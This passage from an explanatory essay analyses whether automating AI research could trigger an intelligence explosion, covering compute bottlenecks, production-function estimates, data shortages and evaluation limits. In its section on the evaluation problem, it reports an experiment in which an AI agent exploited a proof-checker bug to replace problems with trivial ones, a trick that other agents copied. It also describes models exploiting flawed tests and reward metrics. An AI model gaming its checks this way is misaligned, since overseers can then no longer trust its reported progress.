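He also warns that short-term measurements can't establish whether growth will keep accelerating. The outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels of AI that nobody has built, and a small difference near the threshold can completely change the result. Measurements of AI ability are much too rough to detect such a difference.

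An explosion in one ability might also do little for others. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle, and gave the example of programming ability that improves itself without a similar improvement in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Ord thinks that even unlimited computing might not help much where there is no clear way to grade an AI's answers. Fifty-year forecasts are one such case, so AI could become much better at writing software while its forecasts for 2076 improved far less.

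### How big and how fast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined the main uncertainties in one simulation. It starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant, and three things determine what happens:

| | Range used |
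|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8 |
| r at the start, adjusted for limited computing and for AI getting smarter | 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | a millionfold to ten-thousand-trillionfold |

In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so every explosion eventually ends. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times with values drawn from these ranges. They measured the results in years of recent AI progress, counting the gains from both software and computing power:

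| Progress achieved | Chance of happening within a year | Chance of happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to get to OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year is very unlikely without a completely new approach to AI. Their forecast is slower than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought plausible in 2014, which was that AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

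The probabilities come largely from the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose, which they admit involved a lot of guesswork. They gave equal weight to equal ratios, so r was as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. Spreading r this way over 0.4 to 3.6 is enough by itself to give a 58% chance that it starts above 1. They describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

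The initial speed-up also matters, because a large one can produce rapid progress even if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of progress to match three years of total progress. If software progress started eight times faster than before and stayed at that pace, this would take nine months. With the earlier example values, and ignoring the limit on software, it would take about seven months if r were 1.2 and about fifteen months if r were 0.8, with progress slowing throughout in the second case.

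The simulation also leaves out any pause to check that a new system is safe, to assess legal risks, or to let people understand what the AI researchers have done. If a company stopped for a month after every doubling of software efficiency, the ten doublings needed for those three years of progress would take ten months longer, whatever the value of r.

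## Computing hardware, experiment time and tasks that resist automation

A company can copy its AI researchers millions of times, but all the copies have to test their ideas on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden's simulation allowed for this by lowering r, the returns to research effort. How far to lower r is one of the main disputes over whether a software intelligence explosion could happen.

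AI research is largely experimental. To find out whether a change to a training method helps, researchers usually have to train a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public model. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

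### A ceiling on fixed compute

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine, called the constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, let L be the amount of research work, K the amount of compute, and Y the resulting pace of software progress, all measured so that today's level is 1:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with research work. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists often express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

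Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the case of ρ = −0.2 with equal weights. Keep compute at 1 and let the number of researchers grow without limit. L^(−0.2) then shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

So even unlimited researchers could make progress only 32 times as fast. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ:

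| ρ | σ | Pace with 10,000 times as many researchers | Pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | no limit |

In the earlier example, a company replaced 2,000 people with 20 million AI systems, and its software efficiency then doubled every 13 hours, which is absurd. Under the formula with ρ = −0.2, having 10,000 times as many researchers is equivalent to only a 15-fold increase in effort. Duplicated work (λ = 0.6, as before) cuts that to about fivefold, so efficiency doubles roughly every four weeks.

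A ceiling on speed doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion. Suppose that AI researchers immediately raised the pace of progress to the ceiling, and that ideas then got harder to find at the rate β = 0.5. With ρ = −0.2, progress would fall back to today's pace after ten doublings of efficiency, a thousandfold improvement. Those doublings would take about a year, instead of nearly four years at today's pace of one every 4.5 months. With ρ = −0.4, progress would fall back to today's pace after five doublings, which would take eleven months instead of nearly two years. In both cases, progress would then keep slowing unless the company got more chips.

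### What the value of ρ might be

Epoch AI, which first made this objection in detail, took its figure from a 2014 study of American factories that put σ for labour and capital at about 0.7, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought this was low enough to stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to Forethought, other estimates of ρ from around the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. These imply ceilings between about 2 and 100.

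Forethought expects ρ to be higher in AI research for several reasons. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a research programme in weeks, while a factory might need years.

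The factory figures also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a small survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If large experiments become the obstacle, researchers can still make progress by stopping failing experiments sooner, designing better ones, or building better tools around existing models.

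These are good reasons to distrust a number from manufacturing, but they don't lead to a better one. Forethought chooses a value between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings that seem implausible. That is a judgement about how much superintelligent researchers could achieve on today's chips, which is nearly the question at issue. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

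### Four companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek on staff numbers, pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used to train models. The data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024.

Over this period, computing got far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. One that needs the two in fixed proportions won't. The first version of the estimate is therefore the value of σ that best fits

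ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When pay doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much research compute per employee.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it doesn't rise if training compute grows as fast as research compute. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

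The answers differ because the two versions use different prices. A unit of computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than pay. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. With the first price, this looks like companies switching to compute because it got cheaper. With the second, they were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which usually means there is no good replacement for it.

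If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is secure. No company publishes its research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on things other than final training runs, though the two figures may define research differently. The first estimate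 fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices another way.

AI companies could find out much more by randomly assigning extra compute to some teams and extra researchers to others. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### What fixed compute does to r

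Compute can matter a great deal even if ρ is exactly 0 and there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill made their correction to r for this case. The extra AI researchers that better software makes possible still have to share the same chips for experiments. If compute has a weight of α, the condition for an explosion changes from r > 1 to

(1 − α) × r > 1

Ho and Whitfill put α at about two-thirds because they estimated that leading AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. If a company chooses its inputs sensibly, an input's share of spending is a guide to how much it contributes. Doubling the number of AI researchers then adds only about 26% to research effort, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. So r would have to be above 3. Their central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 when multiplied by one-third.

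Forethought says that without a hard ceiling, returns look "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's correction contradicts this, because it assumes no hard ceiling and still puts r well below 1. An explosion could still happen if experiments needed less compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, and the correction disappears.

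But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, better software doesn't help, because it makes both more efficient by the same proportion. Forethought replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is probably the best argument against a compute bottleneck, but the growth of the largest training runs may be what kept software progress going.

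### Algorithms that pay off only in large runs

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress has depended heavily on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms for the main phase of training became about 2.5 times more efficient each year in the largest runs, but only 1.5 times in small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to a nearly hundredfold gain for a leading company and a less than eightfold gain for someone with a small computer.

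The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the standard example of a technique that brings large gains when there is a lot of training compute and relatively small ones when there isn't. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives another example, mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting ability:

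C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A again to 1,000 doesn't raise C any further until somebody builds a larger computer. Under these conditions, an automated research team could make discoveries that would benefit nobody for years.

Researchers with small compute budgets might miss important discoveries. If 20 million AI researchers shared the chips that 2,000 people used, each would have a ten-thousandth of the experiment budget that each person had, even before subtracting the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves. One of them might invent something as important as the transformer, see only a modest improvement in a tiny model, and move on to something else. The company could instead run a few large experiments and have the 20 million debate which ones to run. That would use the compute better, but most of the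 researchers would spend their time competing to have their experiments chosen.

The usual way around this is to test an idea at several small sizes and extend the trend to a large one. AI developers already do this, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve it. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such an improvement gives a large gain only once. Someone who can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. To keep an explosion going on fixed compute, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

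Algorithms may also have favoured large runs because companies were spending their money on them. Companies expected bigger computers every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that made the most of small ones. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong incentive to find such methods. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that rapid self-improvement could still be feasible, though research would have to change direction first. Past data can't show how well that change would work, because no leading company has had to make it.

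### Waiting for training runs

Even a company with enough chips has to wait for training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues consider these runs, which can last three months or more, the most important slow process in AI research. They know of no direct evidence on how much the runs would delay an intelligence explosion. A company can shorten a run by giving it more chips, but if its total compute is fixed, those chips have to come from other experiments.

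One workaround is post-training, or improving a model after its main training run, for example by having it practise on problems with answers that a computer can check. Suppose each round of post-training takes two weeks and makes an AI researcher 10% more productive. Six rounds would make it 77% more productive in three months, before the next main run has finished. Nobody knows how many rounds a model can go through before the gains stop.

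The other workaround is to use efficiency gains to shorten training. After efficiency had doubled ten times, a company could use five of the doublings to make its next model's training 32 times more effective and the other five to finish in a 32nd of the time, which would cut a three-month run to less than three days. Long training runs would therefore slow an explosion most at the start, before there were any efficiency gains to use.

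### Tasks that people still have to do

Research needs compute, and it may also need human work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the production function to all the tasks in an economy, with σ below 1, which makes each task a "weak link". Even if machines did every task but one infinitely well, the last one would still limit total output.

They argue that this explains a lot about past growth. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same sorts of task, and most of the benefit came from moving more tasks over to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. (To find out which tasks firms had automated and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they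 describe as "heroic".)

Their simulations of the future include a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

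AI research has far fewer tasks than the whole economy, and nearly all of them are digital, so it could be fully automated much sooner. But that hasn't happened yet, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also say there is no good data on which research tasks will stay difficult, or on how much those tasks would delay the rest.

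Uneven automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Progress would speed up while AI improved the training steps it was good at, then slow down once the other steps used nearly all the compute. Some methods are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

In a test by the evaluation group METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending more on people kept producing gains for longer. This was a single task and the agents will improve, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI were finding the easy improvements and leaving the hard ones.

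*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that linking several fields of research can produce explosive growth even when the feedback loop in each would die out alone. Better software helps people design chips, better chips help them improve software, and higher output pays for more research in both. As an invented example, suppose that a 1% rise in the level of software raises the flow of software improvements by 0.8%, and the equivalent figure for hardware is 0.7%. Neither loop can keep accelerating by itself, because the figures fall short of 1% by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. If a 1% rise in each also raises the flow of improvements in the other by 0.3%, the pair will explode, because the product of these cross-effects (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is greater than the product of the shortfalls (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

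In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti might agree, since growth in their own model also explodes once people have no tasks left. The two papers differ mostly over how quickly that happens, and history can't settle the question because no past technology took over research tasks as fast as AI might.

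### Chips, power and money in late 2026

The supply of AI computing power is growing very fast. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues use, was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year.

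The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than chip sales alone would imply, because newer chips are especially good at it. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the combined capacity of all chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, and expects this growth to slow. If the number of AI researchers a company can run keeps growing faster than its capacity for experiments, a shortage of experiments becomes more likely.

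All these chips need electricity. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A large nuclear reactor produces about that much. New sites also need power stations and grid connections, and in many places they need the consent of local residents who oppose them.

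Spending is on a similar scale. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion between them in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It also reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in. Companies can borrow to cover such a gap for a while, but they can't keep nearly doubling their investment every year unless revenue catches up.

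### Shortages that delay and shortages that cap

A compute shortage would have different effects before and after AI takes over the research. Suppose that automating AI research takes ten times as much compute as leading companies have now. If their compute grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have enough in two and a half years. If a disaster at a chip factory stopped all growth for two years, the explosion would start about two years later than it otherwise would. If growth fell permanently to 1.5-fold a year, they would need nearly six years to have enough compute. Better software would shorten all these times but not remove the gap between them.

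Once a software explosion had begun, losing the supply of new chips would matter less at first, because the explosion would run on chips already installed. Later, the loss would limit the pace of progress, because the maximum pace in the production function rises in proportion to compute. With ρ = −0.2, a year of normal chip growth would raise that maximum from 32 times today's pace to 80 times. Without new chips, it would stay at 32 times, and ideas would keep getting harder to find. If discoveries also needed larger training runs to be useful, the explosion might stop early, before its best ideas could be tested.

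An energy shortage has much the same effect if it limits only new data centres. A shortage that forced companies to switch off existing ones would slow the research immediately. Either kind would cap an explosion only if it lasted, because companies could otherwise wait for new power stations to be built.

A financial crash might do more damage than either, because it would hit chip orders, power projects and research budgets at once. But the chips would still exist, and whoever bought them cheaply from bankrupt companies might use them to continue the same research. A crash would probably cause a delay of some years, unless investors permanently lost confidence that AI could earn enough to justify larger computers.

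These shocks matter most if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for chip production alone. These figures are judgements more than measurements, but they suggest that a compute bottleneck is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one. The delayed explosion would be much easier to interrupt, because it would need new chip designs, new factories, power stations and a lot of borrowed money, and any of these could run short.

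## Data and practice in the real world

AI systems also need data to learn from, and developers face three shortages. They are running out of human writing to train on. They have few records of how people do most jobs. And when the results of a decision take years to appear, the data needed to identify the right choice don't exist yet.

### Running out of text

Language models first learn to predict text, and each generation has needed more of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data*, estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text were good enough for training, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

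Two years earlier, Epoch AI had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It attributes its later date to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages train models better than collections of books and papers, which made the usable stock about five times larger. Models can also learn from the same text several times, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

Running out of new text to train on would not stop progress immediately. Developers could keep making models larger without adding training data, which Epoch AI thinks could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in training compute before the gains level off.

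AI can also write its own training data. Genewein and colleagues warn that a model trained repeatedly on its own raw output may stop improving or get worse. To keep improving, the model needs to train on output that is better than its first attempt. The game-playing program AlphaZero did this by searching ahead for a stronger move than its first guess, then learning to guess that move immediately.

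### Practice with checkable answers

Like board games, mathematics and code have the advantage that a computer can check the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times. A program gives each attempt a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to write a solution, so more computing produces more practice.

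The model does need to succeed occasionally to learn. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a success.

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far this kind of practice carries over to other tasks. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics with checked answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, graded by a separate model that had learned which answers people prefer.

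| Training | Mathematics test | Coding test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation graded by learned preferences | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Practising mathematics greatly improved the model's coding, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but the benefit was limited. A version trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects scored 30.3% on the conversation test, hardly better than the version trained only on mathematics. The larger gain depended on data about human preferences. Another AI judged the conversations, so even that gain means only that the judge liked the responses more, and it may not help anyone do a job.

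AI companies are trying to make more kinds of work checkable. They have paid professionals billions of dollars to write model answers and long lists of grading criteria, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One supplier, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. But criteria for a financial analysis reflect what analysts think a good one looks like, not whether the recommended investment made money.

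### The Goodhart Singularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this law would apply to an AI improving itself inside a data centre. Its test scores would rise as if it were approaching superintelligence, but the gains would not carry over to the outside world.

Reed starts from the idea that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI systems have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to practise law. He thinks their abilities would be less uneven if they were gaining one general intelligence. He also points to how developers build new skills. The company Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on a practice environment that fixes one observed failure in a leading model.

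Reed's next premise is that AI companies don't have the data for most kinds of practice, and often nobody does. Programmers left behind billions of lines of working code, which is the work itself, but for most other jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to code as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other skills are in that position now. An AI that learned more from each example would still need examples to learn from.

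The remaining premise is that simulation can't fill the gap. An AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is any good. Reed notes that even in coding, human project maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. He also argues, in a version of Hayek's point about local knowledge, that customers partly form their preferences when they choose, so no simulator could include them beforehand.

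If all this is right, AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them, and superintelligence will arrive only as fast as businesses adopt AI. Reed considers whether automated researchers might avoid this by inventing an algorithm that learns new jobs almost instantly once deployed. He doubts they could tell good algorithms of this kind from bad ones without testing them on a wide range of real problems.

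Reed acknowledges that his claims are "bombastic" and partly guesswork. His first premise seems too strong as stated, since the model in Yin and colleagues' study got better at coding by practising mathematics. But both subjects have checkable answers and plenty of written examples, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a job that has neither.

### Davidson's reasons for expecting only a delay

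Tom Davidson reaches the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He thinks that once AI can do AI research, a lack of data will slow an explosion but not stop it. He accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of that research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that shows good judgement about which experiments to run.

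Davidson argues that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job only if it still relied on today's learning methods. During a software explosion, AI researchers could develop methods that learn from as few examples as a person does. If a thousand people in each job then wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience for each job.

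An intelligence explosion driven by better software would not need ever more data, even though AI has always relied on rapidly growing datasets. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now improve their data by extracting what human experts know, and that source runs out once AI is better than the experts. After that, AI would have to create material better than anything it had learned from, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each example. Davidson expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still speeds up.

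That reply works only if the handicap doesn't grow. If the handicap made the second step 1.4 times as long and the third 1.96 times as long, the steps would take 12, 12.6 and 13.2 months, so progress would slow down. The handicap might grow if checking became harder as the work moved further beyond what people understand. Davidson's main reason for optimism is that setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but this is more true in mathematics than in management.

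He also describes a "paradigm tax". AI knows today's methods well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such material will exist, and a system that learns slowly will need more than one paper about it. An AI could therefore match human researchers on old methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. Davidson thinks AI could write the missing material, though this would take resources, until it learned well enough not to need it.

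He would be surprised if all these problems together made a software explosion take more than twice as long. He guesses that AI would then learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within another year.

### How little data, and how good a simulation

Davidson and Reed agree that AI will need some data from the real world, but disagree about how much and how far simulation can replace it. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the dispute as mostly about timing. One side thinks AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research, and the other thinks it might take five years, twenty years or longer.

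People are the best evidence that learning can be very efficient. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more practice. However, the teenager has also spent 17 years learning how objects and people move. AI's own record is less encouraging. Reed cites researchers who attribute most of the improvement in language models' efficiency to better data, and Davidson is unsure how much more efficiently models now learn from scratch.

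On simulation, Davidson distinguishes a trained system from the method that trained it. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Similarly, the way humans learn evolved for life on the savannah but also works for physics. AI companies could develop a learning method on mathematics and code, then test it on a complicated video game, accounting software and a few real jobs. Digital tasks are already very varied, so this partly answers Reed's doubt about choosing between algorithms.

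The history of self-driving cars supports Reed. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which found that a learning process AlphaZero completed in hours has taken decades on the road because safety limits the speed of each round of learning. Robotics offers some support for both sides. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that one company turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. People still had to film the original video and build the system that converted it.

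Even a perfectly efficient learner would have to wait for slow results. Suppose an AI needs N examples, can start k of them a day, and gets each result after d days. Its total wait is roughly

N/k + d

If a learner needs a million examples (N) and can begin collecting 10,000 a day (k), it takes 100 days to begin them all. A learner that needs only a thousand examples can do this in a few hours. But if each result takes five years to arrive, the total time falls only from about five years and three months to about five years. Transformer notes that both sides mostly accept such delays, and that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

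### The evaluation problem

An AI also needs a reliable way to tell whether it is improving. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and think it could make self-improvement stall or go wrong. A powerful AI soon gets top marks on any fixed test. If the test has a flaw, the AI may learn to exploit it instead of learning the skill the test was meant to measure.

Even an automatic check can reward a wrong answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, gives the example of an AI that searches for answers and earns marks according to how many words its answer shares with the correct one. A computer can calculate the mark exactly, but the AI can still earn part of it with a wrong passage that contains some of the same words.

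Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

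People can repair a proof checker, but a test of general superhuman ability is much harder to build because human answers no longer provide a standard to compare against. AI could write new tests as fast as it outgrew old ones, but somebody would have to check that they still measured something useful. The alternative is to judge AI by real achievements, such as scientific progress. Those are harder to fake, but they come rarely and irregularly, so an AI that relied on them would improve slowly.

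### The abstraction barrier

Learning from human writing may also limit which ideas an AI can have. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, hypothesizes an "abstraction barrier", meaning that AI trained mainly on human work can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could derive general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

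This test is very demanding. No person went from pre-Newtonian physics to general relativity either, as that took many scientists more than two centuries and a great many observations. A fairer test is whether a model could take the next step, and researchers have begun to try this.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. When shown a few examples of Python, a programming language invented decades later, the model could write some correct programs of its own, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a program that encoded a message into one that decoded it. Although this is a long way from inventing the computer, it suggests the model had some grasp of reversing an operation.

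The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a more direct test. The developer trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it experimental results that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and trained it to work out why. It scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics test. But the developer chose those results knowing that they had led to modern physics, whereas a scientist in 1900 had to notice which of many unexplained results mattered.

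AI has gone beyond its training data in mathematics. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) mentions that leading models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. People had already stated that problem in their own concepts, so the discovery doesn't refute Lerchner's hypothesis, but it shows how much AI can achieve without new concepts.

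Uzunoglu and colleagues also find that the ability to make discoveries comes with a tendency to make things up, because both require a model to give some probability to statements it has never seen. If a tenth of its plausible new guesses are true, it will produce nine falsehoods for every discovery. A mathematician can discard the nine with a proof checker, but a biologist has to test all ten by experiment. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AIs might still far outperform people even if the barrier limited each one.

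### Learning to forecast

Forecasting seems well suited to training on checkable answers, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) extends the method to events whose outcomes are known only later, and reports substantial gains in accuracy. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 new questions a day, and the three models it trained improved over successive days. In *AlphaBet* (2026), an AI forecasts the same event on several dates and learns from the final outcome each time, so it also practises revising its forecasts.

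But fifty-year questions asked today will have no answers until 2076. For those questions, d in the formula for the learner's wait is fifty years, and better learning methods can't shorten it.

Developers can look for old questions instead. Levine and colleagues built an early version of the forecaster that has read nothing recent. They measured its surprise, meaning how improbable it rated a text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Part of the rise may reflect new vocabulary, and some later text had leaked into the training data, since the model had information about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, but even a few trillion would be a tiny fraction of the 300 trillion available to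 a modern model.

Old questions also all come from the same history. A model that practised on a million questions about the years from 1931 to 1981 might generalise from a single case and predict that a world war would lead to decades of economic growth.

Davidson's plan for learning ordinary jobs doesn't work here either. It relies on recording people who already do the job well, and no one has a proven record of forecasting social change fifty years ahead.

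An AI that excelled at AI research might still become a good long-range forecaster if the skills were closely related. AI research involves some forecasting, such as judging whether a training run is worth continuing. But *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found that language models predicted the progress of AI training runs no better than a baseline that assumed the latest score would not change. When a run had stopped improving, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol predicted further gains 81% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 85% of the time. A small network built to extrapolate training curves made that mistake only 25% of the time. Training could probably correct this bias, since the results come quickly, but these models had not picked up the skill by being good at code.

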